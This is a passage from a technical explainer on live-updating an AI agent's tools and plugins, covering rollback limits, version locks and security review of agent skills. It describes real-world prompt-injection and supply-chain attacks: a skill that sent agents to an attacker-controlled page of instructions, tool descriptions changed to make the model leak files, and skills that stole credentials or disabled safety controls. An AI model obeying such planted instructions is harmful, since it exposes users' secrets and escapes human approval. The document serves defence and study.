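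The proof also assumes every inverse is correct and every change goes through the context. Plugin authors who use only Cordis's existing operations don't have to write any inverses, because Cordis combines the ones it has. An author who introduces a new basic operation has to supply its inverse, and Cordis runs whatever the author supplied. A plugin can also bypass the context, for example by storing a value in a global variable, and Cordis won't clean that up. When the agent writes the plugin, a wrong inverse or an accidental bypass is an ordinary bug in its code, and somebody has to look for it. Containing a plugin that deliberately bypasses the context requires a sandbox.

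### Telling the other components

A Cordis plugin declares which services it needs, and Cordis switches it on when they are available and off when they aren't. In the earlier example, `read_sheet` needs a storage service, and the company moves that service from the local disk to a shared drive. Cordis first stops counting the local-disk plugin as a supplier of storage. It then shuts down `read_sheet`, which can still use the disk while it cleans up, and removes the disk plugin after the cleanup finishes. Once the shared-drive plugin is active, Cordis starts `read_sheet` again using the shared drive.

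Cordis gives each running supplier of a service a number that it never reuses, so it detects a replacement even if the old and new suppliers return identical values. It doesn't detect when a plugin changes its own service in place, so the plugin has to withdraw the service and offer it again before other plugins react. If two plugins each need a service from the other, neither ever starts, but Cordis can detect this from their declarations and report it when they load.

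Cordis also reacts only to the fact that the supplier changed. It matches services by name, so a storage plugin that starts returning dates in a different format still counts as storage. `read_sheet` would start normally and might misread every date. Shi, Zhang and Cui call this "silent behavioral divergence". Cordis currently relies on the package manager to reject incompatible version numbers at installation, which works only if publishers number their versions honestly.

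Shi, Zhang and Cui prove that once a series of live changes has settled, the system is in the same state as if it had started with the final configuration, the file that lists which plugins to load. This is the paper's most useful result for an auditor, who can use the final file to work out which plugins were active without replaying every change, provided that each plugin offers the services it declares.

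Each entry in the configuration has six fields: an identifier, the module's address, two kinds of access setting, the plugin's own settings and an on/off switch. The address doesn't establish which version of the code was loaded from it, and no field records who made a change. A plugin can also change its own settings or turn itself off, and Cordis writes the result to the configuration file, so an auditor who finds a plugin turned off can't tell from the entry whether a person or the plugin did it.

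### The three phases of a module replacement

A plugin's code is often split across several files, called *modules*, and plugins may share a module. Suppose `read_sheet` and a tool named `summarise` both use a module called `numbers`, and somebody edits `numbers` to handle German figures. Cordis replaces the code in three phases.

1. **It classifies the modules.** Cordis starts with the edited file and a list of modules that need a full restart if they change. It follows the imports between files and sorts modules into those it will reload and those it will leave alone. If a group of modules import one another in a circle and it can't classify them, it leaves them alone.
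2. **It finds the stale plugins.** Cordis traces everything that each plugin imports, directly or indirectly. Both `read_sheet` and `summarise` lead back to `numbers`, so both are stale, even though nobody edited either plugin's own file.
3. **It reloads them with a backup.** Cordis removes the stale modules from memory but keeps a copy. For each stale plugin, it runs the inverses, imports the new code and starts the plugin again. If any module fails to import, perhaps because of a syntax error, Cordis puts the copies back and restarts every stale plugin from the old code, including those it had already swapped.

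The third phase prevents a failed import from leaving `read_sheet` on the new number rules and `summarise` on the old ones. However, the restored plugins are fresh copies of the old code. Cordis keeps a plugin's memory across a reload only if the plugin stored it in another component that stayed loaded, so `read_sheet` can lose its cache even when an update fails.

**The backup catches a module that fails to load, but not one that loads and then behaves wrongly.** If the edited `numbers` treats every dot as a thousands separator, both plugins still start normally because the file has no syntax error, but a price of "12.50" becomes 1,250. The loader treats the replacement as successful, so nothing triggers the backup.

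Zhou and colleagues distinguish a *proposed* agent configuration from an *adopted* one, with a decision to accept or reject in between. The only test in this procedure is whether the code loads. The harness has to run any stricter test, such as the comparison on held-out tasks, separately.

### How much evidence there is for Cordis

Shi, Zhang and Cui use Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, to show how common restarts are. The editor runs all its extensions in one process and can't unload the code of just one. On 9 June 2026, 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions contained executable code, so removing any of the 87 means restarting that process and interrupting all the other extensions. Only 7 of the 100 declared that they depended on another extension that didn't come with the editor. These figures cover only one program, and they don't measure how much the restarts affect users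 or whether Cordis would do better.

The main evidence for Cordis itself is Koishi, an open-source chatbot framework. Its community has contributed more than 4,000 plugins over four years. A bot's operator can turn off a plugin while the bot is running, and a developer can save an edited plugin and see it take effect without losing connections elsewhere in the system. Plugins by authors who have never coordinated share services such as databases and links to messaging platforms. Koishi's web console is a separate Cordis application that runs in the browser, so the design works in at least two settings.

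Shi, Zhang and Cui acknowledge that their evidence is observational, comes from one ecosystem and one programming language, and includes no comparison with another design. They haven't measured how much Cordis slows a program down or whether it makes developers more productive. Koishi runs version 3 of Cordis, while the paper describes version 4, which has a redesigned loader.

The case study doesn't report how many removals left something behind, which would be the most direct test of the first condition for a clean swap. People wrote and curated Koishi's plugins, and the paper leaves agents that continually rewrite their own components to future work. DeepSeek Harness now provides such a setting. Its documentation repeats the promise that a plugin's registrations disappear when the plugin unloads, as noze found. But two of the Cordis paper's three authors work at DeepSeek, so an independent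 test would be especially valuable. A simple one would be to load and unload a few thousand of the third-party plugins and compare the harness before and after.

### Waiting until a component is idle

A component may be in the middle of a job when its replacement arrives. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, developed general rules for this situation. They separated a system's structure (which components exist and how they connect) from what the components do, so the rules for changing the structure don't depend on the details of the application.

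Their central condition is that a component must be *quiescent* before the system replaces it. A *transaction* is an exchange between components that has to finish before the system is consistent again. A component is quiescent if it isn't taking part in any transaction, won't start one, and won't receive a request from a transaction that another component has started or will start. To make a component quiescent, the system tells it, and every component that could call on it directly or indirectly, to finish current transactions and start no new ones. Then the system replaces the component.

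Suppose a call to `read_sheet` takes 20 seconds and the new version is ready after 8. Under this rule, the harness holds back new calls, lets the current one finish on the old code, and swaps in the new version at 20 seconds. Swapping at 8 seconds might interrupt the call or remove a service it was still using. A call that never finishes would block the update, so the harness also needs a time limit and a way to cancel calls safely.

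The three-phase reload in the Cordis paper has no separate step that waits for calls in progress. Shi, Zhang and Cui address this with a different pattern, the *rolling update*. The harness loads the new version alongside the old one, and an intermediary sends a growing share of new calls to it. The old version unloads once it has no calls left. New calls don't have to wait, but for a while the same tool name refers to two versions, so the log has to show which one handled each call.

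It is harder to decide what counts as a transaction for an agent. Suppose an agent is adding up totals from twelve regional files and has read five of them when a new version of its `read_sheet` tool becomes available. If each call is a transaction, the harness can switch to the new version before the sixth call. The final sum will then combine five figures from the old version with seven from the new, and it could be wrong even though every call finished properly.

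If the whole sum is one transaction, the harness has to wait until the agent has read all twelve files before replacing the component. The result is consistent, but the agent can't use the improvement on the task that prompted it, and that use was the purpose of toolmaking in Live-SWE-agent. The agent can also get stuck if it calls an installation tool that waits for the task to end while the task waits for the tool to return.

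Later researchers relaxed quiescence to a condition called *tranquility*, which permits a swap during a transaction if the component has already done its part or hasn't begun it. Tranquility doesn't help here because `read_sheet` has read five files and has seven left. A reasonable compromise is to swap between calls and have the agent read the first five files again. Repeating a read is usually harmless, but tools that act on the outside world need a stricter rule because they could repeat a payment or an email.

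### Why no checker can approve every live update

In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) define a live update as *valid* if the running program is certain to eventually reach a state that a copy of the new version started from scratch could also have reached. The program may behave oddly until then.

They proved that validity is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every update. For example, suppose the new `read_sheet` inherits a cache in the old format, which a fresh copy would never have. It runs a conversion routine, clears the old data and carries on as if it had just started. The update is valid if the conversion finishes and invalid if it runs forever. Since the conversion routine could be any program, a perfect checker for updates could also tell whether any given program finishes, which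 Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This doesn't rule out proving that a particular update is valid. Gupta and colleagues give sufficient conditions for validity, although some valid updates don't meet them. Cordis similarly restricts what a swap can do. It discards the old plugin's memory, so the new plugin has no half-finished state to convert, which is partly why its state can match that of a fresh start. A swap in the middle of a call loses this advantage if the new code has to take over the unfinished work. For most tools, waiting for the call to end is much easier than proving that the new code can continue it.

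Validity in this sense also doesn't guarantee correctness. The faulty `numbers` module that turns "12.50" into 1,250 still counts as valid, because a fresh copy of the new version would make the same mistake.

An agent's state includes the text the model has read. After five calls to the old `read_sheet` and seven to the new one, that text contains figures from both versions. A fresh start with the new version would never produce this mixture, and unloading the old plugin doesn't remove its figures. According to noze, DeepSeek Harness can only add to its session log. This helps auditing, but recovery then depends on the harness repeating the old calls or the model detecting that the figures don't match.

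### What removing a component cannot undo

Shi, Zhang and Cui limit their guarantee to what lies inside the *system boundary*. A location is inside if the system can both keep others from changing it and restore its earlier contents, and outside otherwise. A temporary file that only the harness can reach is inside, whereas a file in a shared folder is outside, even if both are on the same disk.

Most operations that reach outside the boundary happen in two stages. The component first opens a channel, such as a connection to a mail server, and then sends something through it. Cordis can undo the first stage by closing the connection, but it can't take back what the component sent. In the formal model, sending an email leaves the context unchanged, so an inverse has nothing to restore. The proof of complete recovery still holds because it only covers what is inside the boundary.

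For an agent's tools, the distinction looks like this:

| Action | What removal can undo | What remains | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file in a shared folder | Close the open file | The file and any copies people made | Delete the file |
| Send an email | Close the connection | The message | Send a correction |
| Charge a card | Close the connection | The charge | Refund it |
| Look something up on a website | Close the connection | The query in the website's logs | Usually none |

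The same limit applies when a new plugin fails to load. If its code sends a message and then crashes, Cordis restores the old plugin, but the message has already been sent.

A harness can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. For example, a storage service could save a file's previous contents before every write, so that an overwrite could be undone. This works only if every program that writes to the file goes through the service, and each write takes extra time and space.

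The system can also withhold output until it has confirmed that it won't have to undo the work that produced it. For example, a new mail plugin could place its messages in an outbox, and the harness could release them after the plugin has passed its checks. This works for monthly reports, which can wait an hour, but not for web searches, because the agent has to send the query to get the answer it needs for its next step.

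If the output has already gone out, the only option left is *compensation*, a further action that brings the situation close enough to where it was. Refunding a charge returns the money, though the customer still sees two entries on the statement. What counts as close enough depends on the application. Deleting a file may fully fix the problem if nobody opened it, but it doesn't help if the file contained salaries and a colleague made a copy.

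Compensating actions run in reverse order, just as inverses do. If an agent placed an order and then booked a courier, it should cancel the courier before the order. But Shi, Zhang and Cui warn that their proof doesn't automatically extend to compensating actions, because someone has to show again that the actions don't interfere with changes by others. Suppose a faulty plugin adds 100 units to a stock record of 500, and a shop then sells 50. Subtracting 100 gives the correct figure of 450, whereas restoring the old value of 500 would erase the sale.

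*Rollback* means returning the system to an earlier version and state. Restoring the version is much easier than restoring the state. Suppose somebody discovers the error in `numbers` after `read_sheet` has handled 200 calls. The copy Cordis made during the reload was only for that reload, so the harness has to get the old code from somewhere else. It can then restore the old version in seconds. But the 200 results are still in the agent's log and possibly in reports that people have already read. To correct them, somebody has to find out which calls the faulty version handled and where each result went.

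## What a version lock does and does not fix in place

Finding those 200 calls requires a log that distinguishes the faulty `read_sheet` from the correct one. Both have the same name, take the same inputs and return the same kind of output, so sorting the calls first requires a rule for when two tools count as the same.

A *version lock*, or *pin*, is a rule that only one exact version of a component may load. Its strength depends on how it identifies that version. Ideally, two tools would count as the same if they always behaved alike, but no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so the practical substitute is to compare their contents.

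Comparing contents can mislead in two ways. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment inside `read_sheet` changes its contents but not its behaviour, which leads to an unnecessary check. More seriously, an unchanged `read_sheet` can start to behave differently if something it relies on changes.

### From a name to a lockfile

The weakest lock records only a *name*. Anyone who can put different code under the name `read_sheet` can get past it.

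A publisher assigns a *version number*, such as 2.1, to its code and can change the code without changing the number unless the registry that distributes it forbids this. Some labels that look like version numbers are meant to refer to different code over time. For example, `amazoncorretto:21` refers to the latest build of Amazon's Java 21. Many packages also accept a range of versions of their dependencies. In JavaScript, a dependency on `^0.32.0` allows any later 0.32 release, and the software vendor Molecule AI warns in its documentation that this could include a malicious release published after an audit.

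A *commit identifier* is much stronger, because changing any file produces a different identifier. Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, saves a project as a series of snapshots called commits. It identifies each one by a 40-character hash of the files, the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. Most of these identifiers use an older hash function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

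A *content hash* depends only on the files, so identical packages have the same hash no matter who published them or when. Modern locks usually use SHA-256, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so two different packages will practically never share a hash by accident. Nobody has found a way to construct two that do.

However, a package usually depends on others. Suppose `read_sheet` uses a library that opens Excel files, and that library uses another to decompress them. Pinning the exact version of the Excel library doesn't fix the version of the decompression library. A *lockfile* lists the exact version of every package in the chain, usually with its hash. It helps only if the installer uses it, so Molecule AI recommends an installation command that takes its versions from the lockfile.

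| The lock records | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The label | All the code and the description |
| Version number | The publisher's label for a release | The code, if the publisher can reuse the number |
| Commit identifier | The files in one repository | Packages from elsewhere |
| Content hash | Every byte of one package | Packages from elsewhere |
| Lockfile | The package and all its dependencies | Linked pages, remote servers, settings and the model |

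A harness can combine several of these into one fingerprint. Let $h$ be a hash function, and let $c$, $d$, $l$ and $s$ be the tool's code, description, lockfile and settings. If $\Vert$ means joining two strings end to end, the fingerprint is

$$F = h\big(h(c) \,\Vert\, h(d) \,\Vert\, h(l) \,\Vert\, h(s)\big)$$

Changing any byte in any of the four changes $F$. The formula includes the description because the model uses it to decide when and how to call a tool. Adding "always call this tool first" to the description of `read_sheet` may change the agent's behavior even though the code stays the same.

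The fingerprint does not cover the model, which also affects performance. Shi and colleagues ran one frozen PluginRSI harness with three models and got held-out scores of 65%, 60% and 52%. An auditor therefore has to know the exact model as well as the exact tools. A company that runs a model on its own machines can hash the weights, but a customer using a remote model has to rely on the provider's version name.

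A lock keeps a component the same only if it meets three conditions:

- It covers everything that shapes the component's behaviour.
- The harness checks it against what actually loads.
- Any change to what it covers requires a new approval.

In 2026, researchers showed how each of these can fail.

### Text that changes behind a link

On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to interview users about their brand and build a web page. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against the skill's file and its GitHub review record, and found no malicious code in the file. The skill directed the agent to a documentation page, told it to treat that page as authoritative, and asked it to handle any installation without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the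 same instructions for a new product. The only problem was that the page's address belonged to AIR instead of Google, whose design tool the skill claimed to use.

AIR changed the page of instructions that the skill pointed to after the skill had passed review. The skill's file and its hash stayed the same, so even a perfect lock on the file would not have stopped the agent from following the new instructions. Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe. AIR kept the test harmless by collecting only email addresses.

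AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Anyone can confirm the weakness without relying on that figure by reading the file, which hands control to an outside page. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. This count measures exposure, not attacks, and many of the links may lead to ordinary documentation.

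The skill's publisher can copy the documentation into the package so that the lock covers it. The copy will go out of date, which is a real problem for a product that changes every week. Alternatively, the harness can store a hash of the linked page and stop if the page changes. This keeps the link, but even a corrected typo would interrupt the agent until somebody approved the new text.

Neither method works for a remote MCP server. Red Hat (2026), a software company that publishes guidance on securing plugins, notes that the server's operator can change what it returns without a commit, a review or an automated test on the user's side. A plugin that pins the server's address fixes only where the agent sends its requests. The user can run the server locally from a locked package if the operator publishes one. Otherwise, the harness can record every reply, which helps an auditor afterwards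 but doesn't prevent changes.

### Agents that did not check the pin

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces for these agents can pin a plugin to a reviewed commit. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that it had received that commit. Git also lets people refer to code by names they choose, and somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the request return different code.

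*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that if the agent loaded code other than the reviewed version, it would still report a clean install at the pinned commit. An auditor would find the approved identifier in the log and wrongly conclude that the reviewed code had run. To avoid this, the harness has to log the hash of the code it loaded instead of copying the identifier it requested.

The fix is a one-line check that runs after the agent fetches the code: the agent identifies the commit it received and stops if that differs from the pin. AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the agent itself turns the pin into files on the user's machine.

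An attacker would have needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: an author who turns dishonest, a stolen account, or a repository that changes hands. AIR had earlier counted 925 skills in active use that outsiders could take over, or already had, through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR calls the whole chain "proven end to end", according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). That slightly overstates the evidence, because AIR demonstrated the takeovers and the faulty pin check in separate research.

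AIR also calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newly reviewed commit, agents that already had the plugin would fetch it again and could receive the attacker's code instead.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
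| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix that Digital Matters could find on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, as Google confirmed on 4 August |

The best evidence from outside AIR is an entry Digital Matters found in OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which describes the missing check. Anthropic's release notes don't mention the fix, so the version number for Claude Code relies on AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed it.

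GitHub replied that its platform doesn't allow the misleading names that the attack on Copilot needs. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. If both are right, a company that takes Copilot plugins only from GitHub avoids this form of the attack, but one that uses Bitbucket or its own Git server is still exposed. Restricting hosts wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

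Google advises those users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says lacks the pinning system the attack exploits. Moving would avoid the faulty pin check, but an auditor is no better off unless Antigravity locks plugin versions in some other way.

A harness that replaces tools while running has to repeat the check at every load, including when it restores an old version after a failed update. Checking the files on disk isn't enough, because a running program can keep using code it loaded earlier. The harness should hash the same bytes it is about to run, because if it hashes the file and then reads it again to load it, someone could change the file in between.

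### Changes that need a new approval

Zenity Labs, a security research group, found a different kind of attack on skills.sh, the cloud company Vercel's public registry of skills. Attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless at first. Once the copies had enough installs, the attackers added instructions to collect and send out passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure counts installs, not people, and doesn't separate installs made before the change from those made after it.

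A content hash would have shown that the skill had changed. But that doesn't help if the harness simply updates its lock to match the new hash. Somebody has to approve the new contents before they load, and the approval has to apply to that hash rather than to the skill's name.

Informal signs of trust can also carry over from one version to the next. A newcomer who saw a high install count on skills.sh could have taken it as a recommendation, even though people had installed an earlier, harmless version. A registry could show a separate count for each version, so that the malicious one would start from zero.

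Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies. A version lock doesn't solve this problem and can prolong it, because it keeps loading the approved version even after that version is found to be malicious. The harness therefore also needs to check an up-to-date list of withdrawn versions before each load.

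MCP tools have a similar problem. A user may approve a `read_sheet` tool whose description is "reads a spreadsheet", and the server may later send a description with an instruction for the model to include the contents of other files in its request. The November 2025 edition of the MCP specification doesn't give a tool definition a version number or hash, and it doesn't require the harness to ask the user to approve the tool again when the definition changes.

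In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) as a remedy. The provider versions and signs each tool definition, and the harness stores the one the user approved. If the definition changes, the harness has to verify the new signature and ask the user to approve it again. This would catch the altered description but not necessarily a change to the server's code, because the signature covers only the definition.

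An approval requirement should also specify whose approval counts. When Claude Code installs a plugin update in the background, the marketplace has approved the new commit without the user's review. A user can reasonably delegate this decision, but the record should then name the marketplace as the approver.

### What a signature proves

A hash identifies a file but doesn't establish who made it. For that, a publisher can add a *digital signature* by signing the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

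Two widely used systems make this practical. Sigstore lets a publisher sign with a short-lived key linked to an existing account, such as an email login, and records the signature in a public log. The Update Framework divides release authority among several keys, so one stolen key may not be enough to publish a release. It also puts expiry dates on its lists of current versions, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep users on an old one. Both provide part of a component's *provenance*, the record of who or what made it, from what, and when.

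**A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.** AIR could have honestly signed `brand-landingpage`, and the signature would have stayed valid after AIR changed the linked page. The attackers on skills.sh could also have signed their copies. A careful user might then have noticed that the signer wasn't the original skill's publisher, but only if they already knew who should have signed it.

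Signatures help more when somebody takes over a repository. If the original maintainer keeps the signing key elsewhere, the new owner can't produce a matching signature, and the harness can reject the update. An attacker who has stolen the account the maintainer signs with can still pass this check.

The value of a signature on an agent-written tool depends on who can use the key. If the agent can sign its own work, the signature shows only that the file came from that agent or from something with the same access. A signature made with a separate key, held only by the person or program that approves the tool, would show that the tool was approved.

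### Locks and urgent fixes

Some security engineers object to strict locks because old versions contain known flaws. Plugin4Shell is a good example. The fix for Claude Code arrived in an ordinary update, so anyone who had locked Claude Code itself to an earlier version kept the faulty pin check. Nothing in the release notes indicated that the update was urgent.

The same case also supports turning off background updates, which could have delivered an attacker's code to people who had installed a plugin months before. Turning them off would have prevented this, but new installations would still have been exposed to the flaw.

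A Java flaw from November 2026 shows how much a lock slows a repair. OpenJDK, the project behind most versions of Java, fixed the flaw on 17 November, after researchers had shown that attackers could run code on several common Java products without logging in. For Java installed directly on a machine, GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) advises teams to upgrade the package and restart every Java process. Where Java runs in a *container*, a bundle of a program and the software it needs, the steps depend on the container's label. A team that uses a floating label, such as `amazoncorretto:21`, has to rebuild and redeploy the container. A team that uses a fixed label has to change the label before redeploying.

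The lock therefore adds one edit, plus the time the team takes to approve it. A floating label doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. On 19 November, `eclipse-temurin:21` still pointed to a version without the fix, so a team that rebuilt its system and assumed it was safe would have been wrong. With a fixed label, the team would at least have known which version it had.

GitLab also describes a stopgap setting that turns off the faulty part of Java without requiring a new version. It can protect a system within minutes of a restart, but it changes how Java behaves without changing the version number, which is another reason to include settings in the fingerprint.

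Most of the dispute is about how long approval takes. A program can check for new versions every hour, test them and prepare the change to the lock, and a person can approve an urgent one the same day. If the team reviews its locks only once a month, a known flaw can stay unpatched for a month. An expiry date on each lock would at least force somebody to look at it again. Waiting a few days before adopting a routine update is still sensible, because other users may discover a malicious release in the meantime.

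### Locking an agent that rewrites its tools

A version lock prevents an agent from changing an existing version of a tool, but the agent can still improve its tools by writing any number of new versions.

PluginRSI already stores its plugins in a form that suits a version lock. Shi and colleagues give each plugin a specification file, which lists its inputs, outputs, prompts and other metadata, and a separate file of Python code. They keep improved plugins as separate variants because rewriting a harness in place can destroy parts that worked. This also lets an auditor compare the variants later. A deterministic program builds the harness from a workflow and a list of plugins, so the same workflow and list always produce the same harness.

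Adding a hash for the workflow, for both files of every plugin and for the outside packages they use would turn that list into a lock. For `read_sheet`, the process could work as follows:

1. The agent writes its revision as a new file and leaves the old one alone. The harness computes the new fingerprint, $F_2$.
2. The host tests that exact version on held-out tasks and stores the result with $F_2$.
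3. A person, or a rule that a person has approved, replaces the old fingerprint $F_1$ with $F_2$ in the lock.
4. The harness computes the fingerprint again when it loads the tool, refuses to continue unless it equals $F_2$, and writes $F_2$ in the log beside every call.
5. If the revision turns out to be faulty, the approver puts $F_1$ back.

After the last step, an auditor can find the 200 faulty calls by searching the log for $F_2$. This works only if the agent can't edit the log, the lock or the program that checks the lock.

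The number of approvals needed depends on when the agent changes its tools. PluginRSI's offline search tried 120 plugin revisions but ended with one frozen harness. A company that wanted to use that harness would have to approve one list of plugins, whatever its length.

Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools in the middle of a task, would need far more approvals. At the 3.28 tools per problem that Claude wrote in the smaller test, 500 problems would require about 1,640 approvals, and the agent would stop for each one until somebody answered. The harness could instead automatically hash every script before running it in a sandbox. An auditor could still establish exactly which code ran, but the person in charge would have approved only the rule that let it run, without seeing the script.

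## What a security review of a new component can establish

Before adding a new fingerprint to the lock, somebody needs a reason to trust the code it identifies. A test on held-out tasks can show that the new `read_sheet` gets more totals right, but a version that also sent every file to a stranger would get the same score. A *security review* looks for harm that such a test doesn't measure. The component may be *malicious*, meaning its author built it to do harm, or *vulnerable*, meaning it has a weakness somebody else could exploit.

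Malicious skills usually look useful. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 82 skills that combined an innocent cover story with a hidden purpose. In 34 of them, a setup step ran the attacker's program on the user's machine. Others searched for passwords and keys, recorded the user's messages or turned off safety controls. One skill sent the user's stock-market queries through a server the attacker controlled.

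In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single campaign planted over 300 malicious skills there. These skills included instructions for the agent to install a supposed prerequisite, which stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

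### Four kinds of review

A reviewer can scan a component for known patterns, have a language model read it, run it in a sandbox or ask a person to read it.

| Review | What it observes | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan | Text and code that match a list of warning signs | What the code is for, or whether it does harm in a way the list doesn't cover |
| Reading by a model | The apparent meaning of the files given to the model | What the code does when it runs |
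| Trial run in a sandbox | The files, programs and connections used during that run | What the component would do with other inputs or on another machine |
| Reading by a person | The apparent meaning, and whether it fits what the organisation wants | Whether the reader has overlooked something |

All four apply only to the version under review and the conditions at the time. None would have caught AIR's `brand-landingpage` skill before AIR changed the page it linked to.

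### Scanning and reading

A pattern scanner might flag any line that downloads a program and runs it. The scan takes seconds, but it can't tell a dangerous instruction from a warning about one. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how their small team ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, with its optional language model turned off. The scanner raised 276 serious alerts. The team read all of them and found nothing malicious.

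Of these alerts, 269 were wrong. Some flagged documentation, and others flagged the team's own security code, which contained the password patterns it was meant to block. The other seven were accurate but didn't reveal an attack. Three of them flagged broad settings that the team had chosen on purpose, and only someone who knew the team's intentions could have judged those. The other four flagged older skills that had the agent read a credentials file directly.

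The team also planted ten malicious skills it had written, and the scanner blocked nine. The tenth sent the machine's environment settings, which often include access keys, to a remote server. The scanner flagged it but rated it only medium. With ten examples, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and the team's skills may not resemble real attacks. The same rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless components, so the team treats a block as a request for human review.

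*MalSkillBench* (2026) provides a much larger comparison, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

No scanner in the table does well in both columns. VirusTotal rarely flags harmless skills because it looks for short, explicit signs of an attack. Many malicious skills lack these signs because the harmful step can be a plausible request in plain English. A language model can recognise such a request, but many harmless skills also contain requests to install something or log in somewhere.

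A model also can't review what it isn't given. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores only a skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to a person. It leaves behaviour found only in the accompanying code to other checks. If `read_sheet` came with harmless instructions and a script that did something harmful they didn't mention, this detector could give it a low score.

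### Running a skill with false secrets

Ji and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built a sandbox called SkillDetonate to observe what a skill does when an agent uses it. A review works as follows:

1. An ordinary agent loads the skill in a closed container and carries out its instructions, including any new ones that the skill writes during the run.
2. When the agent or a script opens a file on a list of sensitive ones, such as a file of access keys, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the real contents.
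3. The sandbox records which programs read and write files, start other programs or open network connections. Once a program has read a marked file, everything it writes afterwards counts as marked, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from.
4. The sandbox raises an alert if marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list. It also raises one if the skill writes outside approved folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

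The markers also let the sandbox follow data through the model. The model receives only the marker, so any message it later puts that marker in must contain something from the sensitive file.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It caught 435 of the 450 malicious versions (96.7%) and flagged 3 of the 150 harmless ones (2%). Without tracking marked data, it would have caught nearly as many malicious versions but flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network, and the tracking shows whether data passes from the file to the network.

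The 2% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only three false alarms in 150 harmless versions. If those versions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4% to 5.7%. The versions came from only 50 skills, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Average detection fell to 87.3% on 622 real malicious skills, also tested in three forms. Ji and colleagues took these from a collection of 703, keeping only the skills whose harmful effect they could reproduce in their Linux sandbox. If the sandbox had missed all of the other 81, the rate would have been about 77%. The lower figure may be the better guide for a marketplace that has to check every skill it receives.

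Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. In other cases, the attack needed a server that no longer existed or an account the testers hadn't set up, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. A malicious skill can also try to detect a sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside one. Ji and colleagues note that no trial run is guaranteed to trigger every harmful behaviour.

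The results also depend on the lists of sensitive files and approved addresses. The rule about marked data might not catch the skill that sent stock-market queries through an attacker's server, because those queries came from the user rather than a sensitive file. Someone would have to ask why the skill needed that server.

The undisguised skills allow a direct comparison of three kinds of review.

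| Review | Synthetic malicious skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 1 of 50 | 21 seconds |
| A model asked whether the skill is malicious | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0 of 50 | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 1 of 50 | 153 seconds |

The sandbox did far better on the synthetic attacks, but the scanner caught more of the real ones. This is probably because real attackers reuse material, as in the ClawHub campaign, and scanners are good at finding copies of known attacks. Ji and colleagues recommend using scanners as a lightweight first filter and basing the decision to trust a skill on the trial run.

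### How often an alert is right

A detection rate of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of alerts are right. That share also depends on how many of the components under review are malicious. Let $p$ be the share that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of harmless components that the review flags. Then the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

For 10,000 components, with $d$ = 97% and $f$ = 2%, the results are:

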